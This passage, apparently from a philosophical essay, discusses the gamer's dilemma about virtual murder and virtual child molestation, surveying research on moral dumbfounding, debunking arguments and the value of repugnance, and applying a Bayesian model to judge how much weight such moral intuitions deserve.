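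This may be true of Greg, but not of Cora, who felt no resistance because she never imagined wanting to molest anyone. An official who classifies games may feel no resistance because the work has become routine. The theory would also be implausible if applied to everyone who kills without resistance in a game, since it would imply that millions of *Grand Theft Auto* players want to kill strangers. Most of them probably never imagine wanting to.

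Resistance may also depend on a person's other beliefs. Todd (2009), in *Imaginability, morality, and fictional truth*, argues that there is no real puzzle about resistance, because what people can imagine varies with their commitments. He suggests that people who believe in objective moral facts may be more prone to resistance. If so, two players who care equally about children might react differently to the same game because they disagree about whether moral facts are objective. Rouillé also expects resistance to vary from person to person, and interprets Patridge's remark that she could not enjoy a game about assaulting children as a report of her own resistance.

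Bourne and Caddick Bourne concentrate on the player's own reasons and leave open how other people should judge the player. Suppose a friend of Cora's refuses to try the text game because she doesn't want to understand its character. The friend has a good reason not to play, but she can't criticise Cora just for lacking that reason. She might still be troubled that Cora didn't hesitate over the sentence, and ask her about it. If Cora turned out to be indifferent to what happens to real children, her friend would have a serious complaint about that indifference, which Cora could have had without ever playing the game.

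## When an intuition about a victimless act counts as evidence

Cora's friend has a reason not to play the text game herself. Many people would go further and say that Cora did something wrong. If asked why, some would say only that it seems wrong. How strong that answer is as evidence depends partly on what one wants to find out.

### Three ways of asking about the dilemma

Hemmingsen thinks philosophers talk past each other because they don't separate three questions: why people have the two intuitions, what the intuitions show about some wider theory, and how people should act.

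Hemmingsen calls the search for the causes of these intuitions the "Descriptive Gamer's Investigation". A colleague in media studies suggested that culture has a long history of stylising murder, which distances people from the real act. That history could fully explain why people accept virtual murder, even if virtual murder is wrong.

The "Gamer's Puzzle" uses the intuitions to test theories. Luck's original problem is too vague for this. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one, so the consequences of each choice are clear. Philosophers can then change one detail at a time, for instance by replacing a push off a footbridge with a button that opens a trapdoor. Luck's dilemma doesn't specify the consequences of either virtual act, so Hemmingsen thinks anyone who wants to test a theory with it needs a similar supply of detailed cases. Montefiore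 and Formosa have made a start on these with their ten-level game.

The "Applied Gamer's Dilemma" is the practical question, and any answer to it has to draw on what people actually think. Some of Hemmingsen's students flatly deny that virtual molestation seems wrong to them. One student's denial is weak evidence, but if the denial were common, the intuition would deserve less weight in reflective equilibrium. Hemmingsen's students also tend to think about consequences by default. If most people do, philosophers may have been too quick to move on from the answer that appeals to harm.

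The causes of an intuition can still matter to whether it is right. Hemmingsen cites the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if our intuitions tend to follow sound moral principles, finding out what triggers them can help us understand those principles. It can also show that something has misled us.

### What follows if an intuition loses its support

In 2024 Luck considered what would happen to his dilemma if Montefiore and Formosa were right that convention explains the intuitions. He says the dilemma has "revelatory force", because a person who finds all three of its claims plausible learns that at least one of their intuitions is unreliable. He compares this person to someone who thinks it is fine to kill cows humanely for food but wrong to do the same to dogs, and who sees no relevant difference between the two. Suppose that person discovers that a microchip in their brain produced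 the feeling about dogs. They then learn nothing more from the conflict, because they already know which intuition to distrust. A habit left over from shooting games might play the same role as the microchip.

However, the person with the microchip has lost only one reason to think killing dogs is wrong, and there may be others, so they have not learned that it is permissible. Luck points out that having no intuition that you are hungry is not the same as having an intuition that you aren't. We therefore still need an argument to establish whether the two virtual acts differ morally.

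Luck considers the possibility that convention explains only why virtual murder seems permissible. The intuition that virtual molestation is wrong would then keep its support, as would the claim that the two acts don't differ in any relevant way. Together these imply that virtual murder is also wrong. A player who came to believe that convention explains their tolerance of virtual murder would therefore have some reason to agree with Tillson.

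The strength of that reason depends on how sure the player is of the two remaining claims. If they are 80 percent sure of each, there is at most a 40 percent chance that at least one is false, so they should be at least 60 percent sure that virtual murder is wrong. If they are 70 percent sure of each, that minimum drops to 40 percent.

The argument also fails if convention explains both intuitions, as Montefiore and Formosa may think it does. In that case only the claim that there is no relevant difference between the acts is still supported, and it implies that they have the same moral status but not what that status is. Luck notes that we would at least know to dissolve the dilemma rather than try to resolve it. He also considers combining Montefiore and Formosa's explanation with Young's theory that a shared convention can make an act wrong. Discovering the convention would then support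 the judgement about molestation, but only for people who can accept the theory's relativism.

Luck's argument assumes that intuitions are evidence. *Ethical intuitionists* think they are, because a moral claim that seems true has some credibility until something undermines it. But Luck cites experiments in which people's intuitions varied with their culture or the order in which they considered the cases, and others suggesting that experts may do no better. Some psychologists also doubt intuitions on the grounds that people often cannot defend them at all.

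### Judgements that people could not defend

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one of their stories, which Young also discusses, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another story, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody is harmed.

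For comparison they used the Heinz dilemma, in which a man has to decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* explains that they expected participants to reason about this dilemma because it gives them competing considerations to weigh. They also asked participants to do two strange but harmless things. Participants were asked to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign a paper, marked as non-binding, that sold their soul to the experimenter for two dollars.

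The interviewer asked participants for a judgement and then argued against it. The share who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20 to 32 percent, so most still objected. Stephen Butterfill's lecture slides, *Moral Dumbfounding*, report that participants made more unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong to do that!", and more often admitted that they could not explain themselves when discussing the siblings than when discussing Heinz. Jonathan Haidt told The Believer that some seemed flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and said with complete poise that it was just wrong.

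Haidt concluded that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, the reasons people gave in the 2024 survey may not be why they condemned virtual sexual assault. It would then be harder to tell from their answers which features of the act they were responding to, though their verdict could still be correct.

This needs more support than one small study can give. McHugh (2018) notes in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that the study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, although it influenced two decades of theories about moral judgement.

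### Whether participants believed the story

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants had a good reason to object, because they didn't believe the siblings would be fine. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences.

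The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom objected to what the siblings did. None changed their mind when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Most dropped reasons they had given earlier, and 15 chose the answer that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. These responses resembled the original result, but all 21 also said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

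Some students dropped reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address, such as the risk the siblings had taken. Taking a risk can be wrong even if no one is hurt, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

Finally, Royzman and his colleagues surveyed 53 students in stages over a semester, looking for people who really had no reason for their judgement. Such students would condemn the siblings' act even though they believed that it was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students held both beliefs, and four of them had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four withdrew the condemnation, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one student out of 53 who kept the judgement and could not reconcile it with his other beliefs.

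This very strict test excludes anyone who says that breaking a norm is wrong even when it harms nobody, though some people may say that only because cases like this one seem wrong to them. Royzman and colleagues also accept that people may have inferred the harm from the wrongness. Butterfill raises another problem in the course notes *Moral Dumbfounding*. The original prediction was that harmless offences would dumbfound people more often than a case like Heinz's would, but the later experiments included no such case for comparison.

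In his own studies, McHugh found that people did not reliably state the principles supposed to explain their judgements, or apply the harm principle consistently across situations. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, found dumbfounding in 20 and 16 percent of participants in two versions of a computer task. Also counting unsupported declarations in written answers raised the figures to 32 and 24 percent. So dumbfounding probably happens, but much less often than the original 68 percent suggests.

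Royzman's objection matters for the gamer's dilemma because philosophers often ask people to assume that a virtual act does no harm. Although the virtual child certainly isn't real, it is much less certain that the player will be unaffected, and people may keep doubting this even when told to assume it. This also weakens the test based on Luck's question about an outlet. If research showed that virtual molestation prevents abuse, someone who still objected might not believe the research. A survey could address this by asking participants how believable they find the assumption and analysing separately the answers of those who accept it.

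### What being lost for words shows

Even a person who is truly dumbfounded may be right. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, looked for dumbfounding outside the West. In their samples from India and from the Middle East and North Africa, the case of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people produced more dumbfounding than any other, including incest and cannibalism. Participants thought it wrong to push him but couldn't answer the argument that it would save more lives. This act has an obvious victim, and many moral philosophers also think it is wrong.

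People may also lack reasons because nobody discusses the subject. In January 2016 a Scottish committee took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without debating any of its arguments. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, people typically hear about taboo acts only when someone says the acts are wrong, perhaps with an expression of disgust, and changes the subject. They learn the verdict without the reasons, so they would struggle to explain it whether or not good reasons existed. The same is presumably true of virtual molestation, which most people have never had to discuss. If they struggle to explain their objection to it, that is therefore weak evidence that they have no good reason for objecting.

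### Explaining an intuition away

Other critics of intuition look at where intuitions come from. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Peter Singer drew on Joshua Greene's work on why people object more to pushing someone in front of a trolley than to pulling a switch that sends the trolley towards someone. Greene's brain scans suggested that the thought of pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional response. Singer argued that for most of human history people could only hurt each other at close range, so we evolved a strong reaction to pushing and none to switches. He saw no moral importance in whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

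Singer concluded that a moral theory doesn't have to fit intuitions of this kind, and he criticised reflective equilibrium for giving them weight. He hoped that some other judgements have a rational basis, such as the judgement that one person's good matters no more than another's.

A similar explanation could account for only part of the gap between the two virtual acts. Evolution did not prepare us for guns, which players use for most of the killing in games, but the 2024 survey found a gap even between two close-up attacks.

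Folke Tersman replied to Singer in "The Reliability of Moral Intuitions" (2008). If the research gives us reason to distrust particular intuitions, such as the one about pushing, he argued, reflective equilibrium can easily take this into account, because its wide form already includes what we know about how people form their judgements. If the research is supposed to discredit moral intuitions in general, he argued, it threatens every attempt to justify a moral claim by argument, including Singer's.

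According to Kahane's "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011), a debunking argument has to show both that some process caused a belief and that the process does not track the truth about the matter. Kahane warned that such an argument is hard to limit to the beliefs it is aimed at, because evolution presumably also explains why we think pain is bad, and utilitarians such as Singer need that belief.

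Tillson's taboo explanation is safer in this respect because it concerns only one judgement, not morality as a whole. It still has to meet Kahane's other requirement. The taboo on anything connected with child abuse isn't arbitrary, since people maintain it because child abuse is terrible. But one can doubt whether it remains a good guide when there is no child. A society has reason to prefer a reaction that is too broad to one that is too narrow, just as people prefer a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off when they burn toast to one that might miss a fire. A reaction that is too broad can be very useful, but it is a poor way to tell wrong acts from acts that only resemble them.

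We have reason to doubt the intuition that virtual molestation is wrong, because there is a plausible explanation of why people would condemn it even if it were innocent. Someone might object that we don't usually ask whether our intuitions have a good track record. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, an online forum post, gives the example of the law of noncontradiction, which says that a claim and its denial cannot both be true. It would be bizarre to distrust this law because we have no experience of worlds with a different logic. But nobody has offered an equally plausible explanation of why we would believe the law even if it were false, so the doubt about virtual molestation doesn't extend to it.

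### Repugnance as a guide

The bioethicist Leon Kass took nearly the opposite view to Singer's in "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), an essay against human cloning. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which people cannot fully articulate through reason. His examples included father-daughter incest, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He did not think horror at such things was suspect because someone could not justify it, so he would not have been troubled by students who could only say that incest was just wrong.

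Critics replied that repugnance has often led people to wrong moral judgments. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that people have used disgust to justify contempt for Jews, women and gay people, and that disgust is typically about contamination, not injury. In *Yuck!* (2011), Daniel Kelly argued that disgust evolved to protect us from poison and infection and only later became attached to social rules. He concluded that it should carry no weight in deciding what is wrong.

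Kass's examples do not help his argument much, because most of the acts are wrong for reasons other than being repugnant. A father who has sex with his daughter is abusing his power over her, even if she says she consents. To show that there is wisdom in repugnance, we would need cases in which people felt it first and found an independent reason later. Such cases probably exist. A visitor might be sickened by the way a nursing home treats its residents before being able to say what the staff are doing wrong. But the residents are victims, and the visitor can find out more about what is happening to them. Where nobody is hurt, there may be nothing more to find out. People have made some of their best-known mistakes by trusting repugnance in such cases, including condemning homosexuality and interracial couples.

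It is also unclear how strongly disgust influences these judgments. In the survey of 53 students, those who felt more disgust at the siblings were more likely to condemn them. But disgust no longer significantly predicted condemnation once Royzman and colleagues controlled for whether the students believed the siblings' relationship would suffer. People may likewise feel disgust at virtual molestation but object mainly to what they think it will lead to.

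Coghlan and Cox claim, more carefully than Kass, that players *ought* to feel self-repugnance, whether or not they do. The fact that people feel repugnance is not enough to support this claim. One would first have to know when repugnance is appropriate, which is what Kass and his critics disagree about.

Kass also worried about people who no longer feel repugnance, and called souls shallow if they have "forgotten how to shudder". His list of horrors included murder, so someone who shares his view could say that players who run over virtual pedestrians without a qualm have lost a reaction they ought to have. A defender of repugnance therefore has no special reason to trust players' tolerance of virtual murder.

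### How much weight an intuition deserves

We can compare these positions by asking how likely people would be to have the intuition if the act were wrong, and how likely if it were not. The bigger the difference, the stronger the intuition is as evidence.

Suppose there are 200 kinds of act, and all we know is that half of them are wrong. Before we consult our intuitions, each has a 50 percent chance of being wrong. Now suppose that 90 of the 100 wrong acts seem wrong to people, but so do 30 of the 100 innocent ones. Then 120 acts seem wrong, and 90 of them are. So an act that seems wrong has a 75 percent chance of being wrong.

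Now suppose that a taboo makes people condemn 80 of the 100 innocent acts. They condemn 170 acts altogether, of which 90 are wrong, so the chance that a condemned act is wrong is only 53 percent. The acts may seem just as wrong as before, but the feeling now tells us hardly anything. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

odds of wrongness after the intuition = odds before × (chance of the intuition if the act is wrong ÷ chance of the intuition if it is not)

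If people have a 90 percent chance of finding an act wrong when it is wrong, and a 30 percent chance when it isn't, their intuition moves even odds of wrongness to 3 to 1. If the second figure is 80 percent, the odds move only to 1.125 to 1. The starting odds matter too. Someone who thinks a victimless act is unlikely to be wrong might start with a 20 percent chance that it is, or odds of 1 to 4. The more reliable intuition would then raise that chance only to about 43 percent.

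In this calculation, a debunking explanation raises the chance that we would have the intuition even if the act were innocent. If that chance also rose to 90 percent, the intuition would not be evidence either way, and we would be back at even odds. This is Luck's point about the microchip, that losing a reason to think an act wrong is not a reason to think it innocent.

It also affects how much weight we should give to agreement. If two people independently had the more reliable intuition, the odds would be 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. But if everybody learned the judgement from the same taboo, the thousandth person to agree adds almost no evidence beyond the first. A survey of hundreds of people can measure how common a judgement is without providing much evidence about whether it is true.

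Nobody can measure these chances directly, because we would have to know already which acts are wrong, but we can make rough checks. If a person also condemns the official who plays a molestation game to classify it, their intuition is probably a response to the subject and not to anything the official does wrong. But audiences accept *Law & Order: Special Victims Unit*, so people do not condemn everything that touches on child abuse. That is some reason to think the taboo is less indiscriminate than the figure of 80 percent implies.

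The method also assumes that an act can be wrong whatever people think of it. On Young's theory, widespread disapproval is part of what makes an act wrong, so it is not evidence of some further fact.

### Applying the same test to virtual murder

To be consistent, we have to test the intuition that virtual murder is acceptable in the same way as the intuition that virtual molestation is wrong. A player who wants to defend every game may be tempted to question only the second, by pointing to the taboo on molestation, while a critic of violent games may be tempted to question only the first, by pointing to decades of exposure to them.

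Suppose that innocent acts seem innocent to people 90 percent of the time, and wrong acts seem innocent 30 percent of the time. If an act is equally likely to be innocent or wrong at the outset, and it seems innocent, there is a 75 percent chance that it is innocent. But if people have seen so many simulated killings that virtual murder would seem innocent 80 percent of the time even if it were wrong, the chance drops to 53 percent. Taboo similarly weakens the intuition that virtual molestation is wrong, because it makes the act likely to seem wrong even if it is innocent.

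The table shows how likely each of the four possibilities is, given that virtual molestation seems wrong and virtual murder seems innocent. Each possibility starts with a 25 percent chance, and taboo and exposure are assumed to work independently of each other.

| Possibility | If both intuitions are fairly reliable (90% against 30%) | If taboo and exposure largely explain them (90% against 80%) |
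|---|---|---|
| Only virtual molestation is wrong | 56% | 28% |
| Both are wrong | 19% | 25% |
| Neither is wrong | 19% | 25% |
| Only virtual murder is wrong | 6% | 22% |

If the intuitions are fairly reliable, they support the ordinary view that only virtual molestation is wrong. But if they come largely from taboo and exposure, they give little reason to prefer any view over the others.

Equal starting chances overrate the ordinary view, because philosophers have looked for a relevant difference since 2009 without agreeing on one. If someone concludes that there is none, then either both acts are wrong or neither is. With both intuitions largely explained away, each possibility has a 50 percent chance, which is the impasse Tillson described. If exposure explains the tolerance of virtual murder but taboo does not explain the intuition against virtual molestation, there is about a 73 percent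 chance that both acts are wrong. In the reverse case, there is about a 73 percent chance that neither is.

So much depends on which of the two explanations is better, and that is partly a question for psychologists. The little evidence there is doesn't clearly favour either. Experience with games made little difference to people's ratings in the 2024 survey, which suggests that playing games is not the main reason people tolerate fictional murder. But people who never play games have usually grown up with detective stories, so almost everyone has had some exposure to it.

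In most of the famous mistakes about victimless acts, society condemned too much. That is a reason to trust tolerance more than disapproval, unless the record is lopsided, which it may be. People who are wrongly condemned can complain, and others may eventually listen. If a victimless act were wrong and everybody tolerated it, nobody would be in a position to complain, so we might never find out.

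Intuitions about new cases may be more useful, because neither taboo nor habit has had time to shape them. Tillson's story about the programmer who secretly mistreats models of his classmates is one such case. Few people grew up with a rule about simulated classmates, so if the programmer still seems to wrong his classmates, that intuition may be better evidence than either of the two in Luck's dilemma. But because the programmer copied real people, the intuition is weaker evidence about how a player treats an invented pedestrian.
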